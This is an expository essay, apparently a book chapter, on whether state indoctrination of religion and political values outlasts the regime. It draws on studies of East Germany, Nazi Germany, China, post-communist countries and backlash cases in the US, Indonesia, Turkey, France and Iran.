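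The specialists in scientific atheism surveyed their students. About 70 percent counted as atheists, but in 1971 only 21 percent of students could explain with any precision what atheism was. Religious students knew the concept best. The lecturers complained of a "naive" or "spontaneous" atheism that was hard to tell from indifference. Some came to prefer believers, whom they considered less selfish than students with no view either way.

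Declared atheism declined among young East Germans between the 1960s and 1990. *Young People on Their Way to Atheism in the German Democratic Republic* (Guigo-Patzelt, 2026) reports this from surveys of 14- to 25-year-olds by the GDR's own youth research institute. The decline appeared both among young people as a whole and in individuals whose views the institute followed. Meanwhile, membership in the Protestant churches fell from about 60 percent of the population in 1964 to about 25 percent in 1990. Some of the young people who stopped calling themselves atheists may have become religious, but there can't have been a large revival while church membership was falling so far. Others may never have been sincere, and felt less need to claim atheism as the pressure eased. Either way, the loss of religion didn't depend on a growing number of convinced atheists.

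Wohlrab-Sahr's interviews suggest that many East Germans did acquire one firm belief, that science and religion are incompatible. Her team talked to 24 families between 2003 and 2006, usually with three generations present. One mother said science lessons had convinced her that religion was nonsense, which made her an atheist but not a Communist. She told her daughter Bible stories, but only as cultural heritage, and the daughter remembered them coming "always with question marks".

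According to Wohlrab-Sahr, secularity outlived the regime because the party had tied it to an Enlightenment idea that people could accept without accepting the party. This would be internalization in Kelman's narrow sense, since the idea fit people's existing respect for science. But people looking back a decade or more after the GDR ended had an obvious reason to present a decision made under pressure as a reasoned one. They often mentioned leaving the church only in passing, in connection with a wedding or a new job at a university.

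The regime therefore seems to have produced mainly an absence of religion, which many people later justified by appealing to science. An absence may also be easier to pass on than a conviction, because children whose parents never mention God usually grow up without religion, even if no one teaches them the arguments for atheism.

### What has happened since reunification

In 1990 East Germans became citizens of a country that gave the churches legal privileges, and the churches had just sheltered much of the opposition to the old government. But while Russians were calling themselves Orthodox again, East Germans left the church faster than at any time under the GDR. They left mainly to avoid the church tax, which West Germany collected from members. Baptisms rose briefly, but not enough to make up for the losses.

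Pickel and Pickel (2024), in *Religiosity, non-denominationalism, and their political consequences in East and West Germany*, find that the religious gap between East and West has largely persisted. Alternative forms of spirituality didn't replace the churches. Having no religion has even become part of a separate eastern identity, the reverse of what happened in Russia.

Young people are the best test of whether secularization sustains itself, because the GDR had little chance to pressure them. Worldcrunch reported on a 2012 study in which more than 71 percent of eastern Germans under 28, who were at most small children when the Wall fell, said they had never believed in God. The figure was nearly the same, 72.6 percent, among those aged 38 to 47, who had gone through the GDR's schools.

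Families now keep East Germans secular, as the state once did. University of Münster's *Families play a key role in passing on religion* (2025) describes surveys and interviews in five countries. In East Germany, the break in passing on religion was already visible among people born before 1948, and half of those born between 1985 and 2003 had parents who were not religious. Grandparents couldn't make up for parents who took no interest. Parents also face a social pressure that no official has to apply. Where unbelief is normal, they find it hard to justify a religious upbringing, according to Olaf Müller, one of the study's leaders.

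Müller and Porada, in *Towards a Society of Stable Nones* (2022), expect that people who have never had a religion will soon be the majority in eastern Germany. Their survey shows how unevenly the two outlooks pass from parents to children:

| Parents | Child never had a religion | Child left a religion | Child has a religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither had a religion | 93.9% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Both belonged to a Christian church | 11.0% | 40.3% | 48.7% |

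*Towards a Society of Stable Nones* reports that parents without a religion almost always had children without one, while Christian couples passed on their affiliation only about half the time. Many of the respondents grew up under the GDR, so these figures partly reflect the state's pressure against religion and don't measure how often Christian parents would pass on their affiliation today.

Even the Jugendweihe, a coming-of-age ceremony, survived under private secular organisations and without the socialist pledge. Families had evidently come to like the party and the presents for their own sake. Religion Watch (2006) reported that demand dropped in 2005 by 50 percent in Berlin and 60 percent in Thuringia, but there were far fewer 14-year-olds that year because East German births had fallen by about 40 percent in a single year around 1991.

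West Germans have been secularizing too. Christian Daily's *Religiously unaffiliated now outnumber Catholics and Protestants in Germany, survey finds* puts the unaffiliated at 47 percent of the whole country in 2024, and Catholics and Protestants together at 45 percent. If the West becomes as secular as the East, the gap will close without any East Germans returning to church. The regime would then have brought the decline forward by several decades, a large effect for people who lived in those decades but not a permanent change of direction.

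### A model of how beliefs pass between generations

The economists Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, offer a simple model that helps explain why removing the pressure needn't bring the old beliefs back. Everyone is either a believer or an unbeliever, and each parent has one child. A believing parent passes on belief directly with probability *a*, and an unbelieving parent passes on unbelief directly with probability *b*. A child who doesn't take after the parent copies an adult picked at random, such as a teacher or neighbour. If *q* is the share of believers among adults, then

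chance that a believer's child believes = a + (1 − a)q

chance that an unbeliever's child believes = (1 − b)q

Weighting these by the number of each kind of parent gives the share of believers in the next generation:

new q = q + q(1 − q)(a − b)

The side that has more success at home grows. If both sides do equally well, *a* − *b* is zero and the share stays the same, whether it is 90 percent or 9. The model includes no term for what a population used to believe.

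Bisin and Verdier then let parents choose how hard to try to pass on their beliefs. They assume that parents judge a child's life by their own values, which they call imperfect empathy, so every parent would like the child to share their beliefs. But parents also want to limit their effort. Believers in a devout town can leave much of the work to their neighbours, while those in a secular town have to do it themselves. Minorities should therefore try harder, and this extra effort keeps them from disappearing. In the standard version, described in *Cultural Transmission and Religion* (Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier, 2020), the population always settles at the same mix, which depends on how much each side minds having a child of the other kind. If believers mind three times as much as unbelievers do, they end up as three-quarters of the population.

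On that version, the believers' share should recover after a campaign ends, because the long-run share doesn't depend on the starting point. There is some evidence that minorities compensate with extra effort. In the United States, religious minorities use religious schools more where they are a smaller share of the population. But a British study found that parents tried harder where more of the people around them were like them. Extra effort can also backfire if parents push too hard.

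Christian parents in East Germany don't seem to have compensated successfully, since half the children of Christian couples became unbelievers. Perhaps the campaign made parents care less about passing on their faith, which would lower the level at which belief settles. Or perhaps parents find it harder to raise a believer without a congregation and other religious families nearby. The Münster study found that regular contact with a religious figure helps young people keep their family's tradition, which supports the second explanation. Bisin and colleagues note that when parents and surroundings reinforce each other, a society can have more than one stable mix of beliefs. A hard enough push could then move it from a religious mix to a secular one, where it would stay after the push ended.

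### A worked example with a state added

To see how a state might provide the push, suppose it supplies 80 percent of the influence on children outside the home and always favours unbelief, while ordinary adults supply the other 20 percent. Believers start at 90 percent of the population. Believing parents, who are afraid to say much, pass on their belief directly with probability 0.2, while unbelieving parents pass on their unbelief directly with probability 0.7. These numbers are invented, not estimates for the GDR.

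A child who looks outside the home now finds a believer to copy with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The calculation then runs as follows:

- A believer's child believes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.344.
- An unbeliever's child believes with probability 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054.
- The new share of believers is 0.9 × 0.344 + 0.1 × 0.054 = 0.315, or about 31 percent.

Repeating the calculation from there gives about 9 percent after two generations.

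Without the state, and with both kinds of parents equally likely to pass on their views, the share of believers would stay at 9 percent indefinitely. Even if believers became far better at passing on their views, succeeding with probability 0.9 against 0.5 for unbelievers, their share would rise only to about 12.5 percent after one generation. With those probabilities, they would need seven generations, or roughly two centuries, to become a majority again. Growth is slow at first because there are few believing parents and few believers for other people's children to copy.

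We can also change one thing at a time to see which part of the pressure does the most damage:

| Conditions, starting from 90% believers | Believers after one generation |
|---|---|
| Believing parents mostly silent (0.2 against 0.7), no state influence | 85.5% |
| Both kinds of parents equally successful (0.7), state supplies 80% of outside influence | 68.4% |
| Both pressures together | 31.5% |

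Frightening parents does little by itself to reduce belief, because most of their children pick it up from the neighbours. Taking over the schools does more, but believing parents can still offset much of the effect. Doing both causes the large drop in belief, because each pressure removes what would have offset the other. The GDR did both by penalizing parents for raising their children religiously and filling the children's days with its own lessons and clubs.

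The model leaves out adults who change their minds. In the GDR, many adults left the church, so religion declined faster than it would have through inheritance alone. In Russia, many adults who had grown up without religion later took it up, so a low share of believers isn't always permanent. East Germans were just as free to return after 1990, but that freedom didn't give them a reason to believe. In Plough's *Why We're Still Atheists*, a German writer recalls a priest arguing for faith at a wedding. The writer couldn't decide to believe in God, just as the priest couldn't decide to stop. Locke's point about force also applies to removing it, which can't restore belief either.

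Stolz and colleagues suggest four reasons why the GDR succeeded where other Communist governments didn't. Protestants had a weaker religious identity than Catholics. The GDR applied pressure steadily and avoided making martyrs. The Nazi past had tainted Germanness, so the churches couldn't draw on national identity as the Polish and Russian churches did. And the Nazis had already weakened the churches before the Communists came to power.

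These suggestions are untested, and with so few countries to compare, it's hard to separate them. The point about national identity has the most support from elsewhere, since it also fits the contrast between Russia and Estonia.

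## Political values taught to the young

The East German party got nearly every 14-year-old to pledge allegiance to the state at the Jugendweihe, but the main thing families went on passing down was an absence of religion. This leaves open whether a state can give children political beliefs that outlast it, such as hatred of a minority, trust in officials or a preference for a planned economy. Many governments have assumed that it can, and that children are easier to win over than adults.

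The second assumption rests on what political scientists call the impressionable-years hypothesis, that people form their basic political outlook while growing up, usually by early adulthood, and change it little afterwards. The rival view, lifelong openness, is that people keep adjusting their opinions in response to what happens to them. If the first view is right, a few years of school under one regime could instill political values that last through decades under the next, while the first regime should have little effect on the views of its older subjects.

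If people who grew up under a regime do hold more of its views decades later, its lessons may have persuaded them. Or they may have drawn their own conclusions from living under the system, as someone who has always had a state job may come to think that the state should provide jobs. Or their parents may have already held the views and passed them on, so that school added little. Most regimes changed schools and daily life at the same time, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

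### Germans who were children under the Nazis

The Nazis taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum, and 45 of the 105 pages in the official handbook for training the Hitler Youth were about race. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects of this teaching in surveys from 1996 and 2006. About 5,300 people of German descent, in 264 towns and cities, had answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

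About 10 percent of those born in the 1930s met this test, compared with about 4 percent of the whole sample. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the 1930s group was 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else. The gap shrinks to 3.9 points if we compare them only with others born before 1950, which leaves out the more tolerant younger generations. Average opinion differed less. Across all seven questions, the 1930s group scored 0.35 points higher than other Germans, equivalent to about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

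Something about growing up in those years therefore had an effect that was still detectable half a century after the regime fell. We can't calculate how much of the effect persisted, because nobody asked these people the same questions in 1945. Some respondents surely also hid their opinions from the interviewer, and older Germans may have been franker than younger ones.

The differences between birth years don't match the amount of Nazi schooling, though. A child born in 1935 had less than four years of it, while one born in 1925 had six or more and then the Hitler Youth. Yet people born in the 1920s included fewer than half as many committed antisemites as those born in the 1930s. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men joined the Waffen-SS, the SS's own fighting divisions, and died in the war. They support this by showing that fewer men of this age survived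 in places with more antisemitic activity, and that women born in the 1920s do show the effect. The explanation is plausible, but people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, when those born in the 1920s were already adults or nearly so. Comparing birth years can't separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of schooling.

Voigtländer and Voth attribute children's antisemitism to schools and youth groups, partly by ruling out other influences. The number of radios, cinema seats and party members per head varied from town to town, but none of these predicted how antisemitic the local children became. However, every town had Nazi schools, so comparing towns cannot show what would have happened without them.

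Older prejudice did predict the effect. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran for parliament and won over 40 percent of the vote in some districts. Among most Germans surveyed, an extra 10 percentage points of the vote for these parties was associated with a share of committed antisemites only about 0.4 points higher, compared with about 4.4 points among those born in the 1930s. As Sokol (2015) reported in the Jerusalem Post, Voth concluded that indoctrination can last surprisingly well but has to be compatible with something people already believe.

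That claim is a little stronger than the study's estimates support. People born in the 1930s were 4.3 points more likely than others to be committed antisemites even where the anti-Jewish parties had won no votes. Where those parties had won 10 percent, the excess was about 8.3 points. Earlier prejudice roughly doubled the effect, but much of it appeared even where no earlier prejudice was recorded. Some of the towns with no votes for these parties had no anti-Jewish candidate, so they may have been less tolerant than they appear.

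### New textbooks in China

China came much closer to changing only the lessons. Between 2004 and 2010, its provinces introduced new high-school textbooks in different years, and pupils who started school a year apart studied from entirely different politics books. The word "election" appeared twice in the old book and 120 times in the new one. The government openly wanted the new books to shape pupils' outlook, hoping pupils would see officials as bound by law and China as having its own socialist form of democracy, be wary of unrestrained markets, feel part of a nation that included its ethnic minorities, and care more about the environment.

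Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They used difference in differences, which works like the comparison of East and West Germany. They measured how answers changed from one year's students to the next in a province that had just switched textbooks, then subtracted the change between the same years in provinces that hadn't. Neither lasting differences between provinces nor a nationwide change of mood can explain the remainder.

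Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the books hadn't just made students more trusting. The new books had no reliable effect on national identity, and views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended, perhaps because students thought protecting it would slow economic growth.

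Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopt a view among those who wouldn't otherwise have held it. If 40 students in 100 would have trusted the courts anyway and the book raises this to 52, it has persuaded 12 of the other 60, a rate of 20 percent. The median rate across all the questions was 8 percent, and the rate exceeded 20 percent for more than a quarter of them. Earlier research estimated the rate for the American channel Fox News at 3 to 8 percent.

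Only 18.6 percent of the students invited to the online survey answered it. The researchers therefore took paper questionnaires round the dormitories to students who hadn't, and 347 of the 446 they approached filled one in. The effects ran in the same direction in both groups on 8 of 12 measures, which is reassuring, though the match is imperfect. Peking University students are also unusual. They had learned their textbooks better than almost anyone, which would make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for liberal views, which might make it smaller.

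Some students may have learned only what they were supposed to say. Widespread pretence is unlikely, since many were willing to be critical: 65 percent rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. But the effects were small, so a small shift in what students thought they ought to say could still explain them.

This is still the best evidence that teaching by itself can change political views, because both groups of students lived under the same government and had similar backgrounds. It is also the closest historical parallel to a slanted AI tutor. It doesn't show whether the views would outlive the regime, because the students had left school at most a few years earlier and still lived in a country whose newspapers and officials repeated the same message. In the terms used earlier, the change may be either maintained or self-sustaining.

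### East Germans and the welfare state

East Germany shows how political views can change after a regime ends. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people in need of care. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say that this was mostly or only the state's job. In 1997 the gap was between 15 and 18 points, depending on the group in need, after adjusting for income, education and similar factors. By 2002 it had narrowed by roughly 4 to 6 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that, at this pace, the gap would close within 20 to 40 years.

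By the panel's 2017 survey, the gap between East and West was closing more slowly. Between 2002 and 2017, it narrowed significantly only on help for the unemployed. On help for the sick, it shrank by 1.5 points, to almost 10. A straight line drawn through two surveys can be badly misleading. Extending the 2002–2017 trend would put agreement on help for the sick roughly a century away and agreement on help for people needing care two centuries away, but both projections depend on changes too small to distinguish from zero.

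Among the 2,327 people who answered all three surveys, East and West Germans drew closer on some questions up to 2002 but showed no significant movement after that. Most of the later narrowing came from older people dying and younger ones joining the survey. West Germans had also become more supportive of state provision, so a narrower gap didn't always mean that easterners had given up a socialist view.

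NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the original research, mentions school lessons on the virtues of communism as one possible reason East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did. The age pattern suggests that lessons weren't the main reason. The gap was widest among people born before 1946, many of whom had left school before the GDR existed, and narrower among those born between 1961 and 1975, most of whom had spent all their school years there. Even easterners who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 wanted more from the state than westerners did. They had rejected the party, but after years of living in a country where the state provided so much, they may have seen that as normal.

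The gap may also come from what happened after reunification. Many easterners lost their jobs in the 1990s, and the first of these surveys was taken seven years after reunification. Adjusting for regional unemployment cuts the estimated gap by only about a quarter to a third, but a regional unemployment rate is a crude measure of how losing a job at 50 affects someone's politics.

Support for state provision has also passed to people who never lived in the GDR. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent favoured it more, though the difference was clear only for support for families and, less firmly, for the old. Being born in the East made no difference once parents were taken into account. In both East and West, parents who favoured state provision tended to have children who did too. With fewer than 900 young people in the sample, the evidence is suggestive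 at best, but it points to parents passing the attitude on at home.

### Childhood against adulthood

To find out whether early or late exposure matters more, researchers have to separate the effect of years lived under a regime from the effect of age. Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2014), in *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes*, did this with surveys from 14 formerly communist countries, taken in 1990–92 and 1998–2001. Where communism lasted 45 years, a 55-year-old and a 75-year-old may both have lived through all of it, so a difference between them can't come from the length of their exposure. Communism also started decades earlier in Russia than in Poland, so people of the same age in the two countries lived under it for different lengths of time.

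They counted the years each person had spent under communism from the age of six, and then split them into childhood and adulthood. The table gives the change in two indexes of support for each extra year, comparing people within the same country:

| | Each year from age 6 to 17 | Each year from age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for democracy | −0.007 | 0.000 |
| Support for capitalism | −0.005 | −0.003 |

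School-age years under communism lowered support for democracy and adult years had no effect, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. On capitalism, the effects per year of childhood and adult exposure are too close to tell apart statistically. Because adulthood lasts longer, thirty years of communist adulthood would lower the index by 0.09, compared with 0.06 for twelve years of communist childhood.

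The same two political scientists later changed their emphasis. Using the World Values Survey, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2017) found in *Communism's Shadow* that people in formerly communist countries supported democracy and markets less, and a welfare state more, than people elsewhere. Years lived under communism explained these differences much better than the present condition of a person's country did. In a 2018 interview published by the Berlin research centre ZOiS, *The effects of living through communism*, Pop-Eleches said that adult experience had shaped views on democracy, markets and welfare to a large extent.

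Gender equality was the exception. People who lived under communism as adolescents supported it more, as the regimes wanted, but living under communism as an adult reduced support. Tucker suggested in the interview that schools were one of the few places where these governments applied what they taught about women. Adults lived mostly outside school, where family life and political leadership stayed traditional. If he is right, even the effect on the young came partly from experience, since girls and boys could see the principle applied at school.

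The impressionable-years hypothesis fits these results poorly as a general law. The German antisemitism figures fit it loosely, but the children most affected were 15 or younger when the regime fell, and versions of the hypothesis that stress late adolescence and early adulthood would predict a stronger effect on people somewhat older. The Chinese students were the right age, but Cantoni and colleagues had no older group who read the same textbooks for comparison. East Germans' views on the welfare state seem to have formed over a lifetime. The book's result on democracy also counts against another explanation, that lessons matter most for subjects remote from daily life and experience matters most for subjects like pensions and jobs. That explanation could still hold if ordinary adults saw more of one-party government than one would think.

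### When home and school disagree

The results more consistently suggest that a taught value lasts best when a child's home and surroundings don't contradict it. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth member, later wrote that children like him had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to oppose what they were learning, and that few were. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, found evidence that antisemitic attitudes pass from parent to child. In their later study, towns where the 1930s generation was especially antisemitic also had more antisemites among people born after 1945, and even after 1975, than the towns' voting records before the First World War would predict.

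After 1945, official opinion in Germany turned firmly against antisemitism, yet some of those children kept it. Public contradiction therefore doesn't always end a belief. The support that sustains it may come from relatives and neighbours.

Churches could be a source of disagreement under communism. In the 2014 study, each year under communism turned Orthodox Christians against capitalism about twice as much as it did Catholics, while Protestants were hardly affected. Orthodox churches had traditionally been more accommodating towards rulers. East Germany was the only one of the 14 countries where longer exposure to communism didn't go with weaker support for democracy, and Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that access to West German media may be one reason. Neither comparison isolates the effect of churches or media, because people who resisted the regime's teaching were more likely to stay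 in a church, and East Germany, unlike its neighbours, was absorbed into a rich democracy.

Some of the Chinese evidence points the other way. The new textbooks worked about as well on students whose parents weren't Communist Party members as on those whose parents were, and about as well on students who followed foreign media as on those who didn't. This is a weak test, because a parent outside the party isn't necessarily a critic of it, but few others look at individual families. The German study had to infer what parents thought from how their town had voted a generation or two before.

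Anja Neundorf and colleagues have compiled expert ratings of political indoctrination in schools and the media for about 160 countries since 1945. The ratings can show where a government controlled the curriculum tightly, which would let researchers compare many more regimes than Germany's and China's. They can't show what parents told their children at home. A proper test would need to record that while the regime was in power, then find the same children years after it ended.

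## When pressure produces the opposite

What a school teaches can last for life if the child's home doesn't contradict it. But if the school attacks something the parents care about, the lesson may backfire. Some governments have left people more attached to their religion or nationality than they would have been without interference.

Backlash occurs when pressure leaves people further from the intended belief than they would have been without it. It differs from a rebound like Russia's and from plain failure, in which people end up believing what they would have believed anyway. A general trend towards assimilation can hide backlash. Suppose 40 percent of a minority marry within the group, the state bans their language, and a generation later the figure is 30 percent. That looks like assimilation, but if the figure fell from 40 to 20 percent in a similar province without a ban, the ban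 probably kept it 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been.

### Four ways pressure can backfire

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the best-known explanation in 1966. When people think they are free to do something and somebody threatens that freedom, they feel an urge to get it back, which Brehm called reactance. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or turn against whoever forbade it. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters to them, and it doesn't arise if they never thought they had the freedom, so a child born after the last church closed may not feel it. People also have to notice the threat, so hidden influence, including a chatbot's, might not provoke reactance.

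In the early 1970s, the county around Miami banned detergents containing phosphates. The marketing researcher Michael Mazis found that people in Miami rated these detergents as more effective than people did in Tampa, where shops still sold them. But a bigger threat doesn't always produce more reactance. In the forbidden-toy experiment, children wanted the toy no more after a severe threat than after the experimenter had simply taken it away. Whether a restriction is certain also seems to matter. In 2012, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a planned cut in speed limits. People tended to resist the cut if it might not happen, and to come round to it if it was certain.

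Parents can also make up at home for what a school takes away, as they do in the Bisin and Verdier model. This explains why a campaign might fail, but not why it would backfire. If a school stops providing half of a child's German upbringing and his parents replace exactly that half, he ends up as German as he would have been anyway. In *Backlash*, the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka (2016) suggests that the influence of friends can add to that of parents. When many parents try harder at once, their children reinforce each other's German identity, and the total effect can exceed what the school took away.

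Pressure can also change who stays in a group. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that demanding sacrifices from members strengthens a religious group by driving away people who want the benefits of membership without contributing much. Persecution may work the same way. Suppose a congregation has 40 devout members who score 80 on a scale of commitment and 60 lukewarm ones who score 30, for an average of 50. If harassment drives out 50 of the lukewarm members, the remaining members' average is 70, although nobody has become more devout. The harassment causes backlash only if the remaining members, who now mix mainly with committed people, become more committed themselves.

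Finally, opponents can organise. If the state opens a school that the local clergy distrust, the clergy have a reason to open their own nearby, and the clergy's school may teach children more religion than they would otherwise have learned.

### The ban on German in American schools

Before the First World War, Americans generally saw German immigrants as well integrated. Many of the immigrants' children went to Lutheran or Catholic schools that taught partly in German. After the United States entered the war in 1917, anti-German feeling helped push 23 states to restrict foreign languages in elementary schools, including private and church schools. Ohio and Indiana passed laws in 1919 that specifically named German. The Supreme Court ended the restrictions on private schools in 1923.

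Fouka studied the sons of German immigrants in counties along the borders that these two states share with Michigan and Kentucky, which had no language law. She found 30,987 of them in the 1920 census and traced 14,593 to the census of 1930 or 1940. Using difference in differences, the same method as the study of Chinese textbooks, she compared men young enough to have been at school under the ban with men who were too old, and checked whether the gap between the two groups differed between the states with the ban and those without it.

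The men who had been of school age under the ban gave their own children names that were more German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert. In army records from 1940 to 1942, they were also about 7 percentage points less likely than expected to have volunteered, when only 13 percent of younger men volunteered. They were 7 to 9 points more likely to marry another German American, but this is the weakest of the three results because it appears only after adjusting for how many German partners were available, and many of the younger men were still single in 1930.

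Greater hostility to Germans in Ohio and Indiana, rather than the ban, may have caused the difference. Fouka replies that Michigan had a similar campaign against German, which failed largely for accidental reasons. Hostility also peaked during and just after the war, when it should have affected the marriages of older men at least as much as those of younger men. The effect on names was largest for men born between 1907 and 1912, who spent the longest under the ban. Italian Americans, who had no comparable network of schools to lose, showed no drop in volunteering. These are good answers, but comparing only four states can't rule out every other difference between them as the cause.

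The ban affected families differently. Men with a German father and a non-German mother gave their children, if anything, less German names, although they volunteered less too. Across both kinds of family, the ban had no clear effect on assimilation, because it made the two groups diverge. The reaction in names was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church put the most emphasis on schooling in German. It was also stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population, as we'd expect if parents in small minorities try harder to pass on their culture. For direct evidence of this effort, *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) compares Sunday-school enrolment between 1916 and 1921 in states with and without a ban.

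The ban helped end schooling in German. Most church schools never brought the language back, even after the Supreme Court allowed it. But the attempt to make the children more loyal Americans backfired.

Economists who studied immigrant children more broadly found that English-only laws had very little effect. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for research on institutions, the laws made these children no more or less likely to speak English, stay in school or serve in the Second World War. The laws did improve English literacy among children in city centres and those whose parents were illiterate or not fluent. This is compatible with Fouka's result, because most immigrant groups had fewer schools of their own to defend, and because some of the men who served had been drafted.

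### Indonesia's 61,000 schools

Between 1973 and 1980, President Suharto's government used an oil windfall to build as many as 61,000 primary schools in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. The schools taught in Indonesian, the national language, and promoted Pancasila, the state's secular ideology. In the same years, the government forced the Islamic parties to merge and tried and failed to bring religious schools under the education ministry. Families could still choose an Islamic school, so the building programme was much less coercive than a ban. Some preachers still warned against the state schools, calling them "school in hell", a play on the official abbreviation.

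The government built the most state schools where many children were out of school, and Islamic schools were often already strong in those places. A simple comparison could therefore mistake existing piety for a reaction to the new schools. *Religion, Education, and the State* (Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx, 2025) accounts for this by letting districts that started with different enrolment and numbers of Islamic schools follow different trends. It also tracks each village after its first new state school opened.

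Islamic primary schools then opened at about twice the usual rate for six years. Openings of Islamic junior secondary schools peaked six to nine years after the state school arrived, when its first pupils were ready to move up. The response was stronger in villages with more religious endowments and better rice land. The price of rice had almost quadrupled in 1973, which left many farmers with more to give.

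Timetables from 2018–19 show that Islamic schools founded after 1972 taught more religion in districts where the state had built more schools, so they didn't win pupils by becoming more like state schools. For each extra state school per 1,000 children, religious subjects took up another 2.4 percentage points of classroom time at junior secondary level. Across Islamic day schools, religious subjects took up an average of 26 percent of classroom time.

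Children who grew up with the programme were less likely to finish their education at an Islamic primary school. But each extra state school per 1,000 children made them about 5 percent more likely to attend an Islamic school at some level. A shortage of school places could explain this without any resentment. Oil revenue collapsed in the early 1980s before the government had built enough secondary schools, so children who wanted to continue might have found places only at Islamic ones. Girls had another reason from 1982, when the government's uniform rules in effect banned the veil in state schools. Girls young enough to be affected moved towards Islamic schools more than boys did.

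The results on identity are harder to explain by a shortage of school places. Bazzi and colleagues compared people aged two to six in 1974 with people already too old for the new schools. The younger group was no more likely to speak Indonesian at home, but more of them could read Arabic. In a 2008 survey, each extra state school was associated with a 19 percent rise in an index of religious practice, which included praying five times a day and fasting in Ramadan. Parents in the younger group also passed on Arabic to children who attended non-Islamic schools.

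The adults seem to have reacted even sooner. The ruling party's vote share fell by 2.5 points for each extra school per 1,000 children between 1971 and 1977, a decade before the first of these pupils voted. These elections were neither free nor fair, but Bazzi and colleagues found no sign that suspicious results were more common where the government had built more schools.

People became more observant but did not clearly turn against a secular state. The programme had no detectable effect on support for Pancasila or for Islamic law, though both estimates are imprecise.

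### Secular schools in Turkey and headscarves in France

Turkey's government went further and abolished religious schools in 1924, as part of the reforms that *Rising authoritarianism and changing education policies of 21st century Turkey* describes. Fouka, citing the economist Seyhun Sakalli, counts the secularization of Turkish education as a case of backlash. The state later allowed schools for training imams and preachers, and many families used them as a religious alternative to ordinary schools. Benzer and Tukiainen studied how such schools worked alongside Islamist youth organisations, and found that men from the generations exposed to them were more religious and more active in Islamist politics.

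A later Turkish reform had its intended effect. *Does Secular Education Impact Religiosity, Electoral Participation and the Propensity to Vote* (Cesur and Mocan, 2013) examined a 1997 law that raised compulsory secular schooling from five years to eight. Women who got more schooling because of the law were less likely to call themselves religious or to wear a headscarf. The law also closed the lower grades of the religious schools, so Turkish parents had no legal religious alternative for a 12-year-old, whereas Indonesian parents who disliked the state school could send a child to the Islamic one nearby. This may explain the different outcomes, although the two studies also used different samples and questions.

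In 2004 France banned headscarves and other conspicuous religious symbols from state schools. Aala Abdelgadir and Fouka found in 2020 that fewer of the Muslim girls affected completed secondary school, and that they felt more discriminated against. The ban seems to have strengthened both their religious and their French identities, perhaps because the girls felt a need to insist on both when the law implied that they had to choose. Jean-Paul Carvalho's economic model had predicted that bans on veiling could increase religiosity. In the model, the veil lets devout women study and work among strangers without losing standing in their own community, so a ban can keep them among more religious people.

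### Has compulsory religion made Iranians less religious?

Since 1979, Iran's government has enforced religious law on dress, alcohol and much else. Cavedon, in *Iran Learns Locke the Hard Way*, argues that this has led more and more Iranians to reject the official faith, as Locke predicted. In a confidential survey in 2020, only 40 percent of Iranians called themselves Muslim and fewer than a third called themselves Shi'ite, though the official census counts nearly everyone as Muslim.

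GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, ran that survey online and recruited people through social media. This helped protect respondents from officials in Iran, where courts can treat leaving Islam as a capital crime. But people chose whether to take part, and those angry with the government had more reason to. GAMAAN weighted the answers to match the population's age, sex and education, which can't correct for differences in anger at the government. About 8 percent of respondents said they were Zoroastrian, which would mean millions of people nationwide, while the census counts only tens of thousands. Many of these respondents were probably expressing a preference for pre-Islamic Iran or contempt for the present government.

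Surveys that interview a random sample in person avoid this problem, but respondents may be afraid to answer honestly. The two methods therefore probably err in opposite directions, and the true share of Muslims probably lies between 40 percent and nearly everyone. That range is too wide to be very informative, but the trend is clearer. A government survey that leaked in 2024 reportedly found that 73 percent of Iranians wanted religion separated from the state, up from 31 percent in 2015, and fear should have lowered that number. Still, a devout person can want the clergy out of government, so this is better evidence of political backlash than of lost faith.

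Iranians have also become more urban and better educated since 1979, and religion has declined in many countries without compulsion. Atac and Adler (2025), in *Religious rebound, political backlash, and the youngest cohort*, distinguish gradual decline, in which each generation is a little less religious than the last, from changes that come when religion takes on a political meaning. Political backlash should appear fairly suddenly and affect the government's opponents most. Testing this in Iran would require decades of trustworthy surveys.

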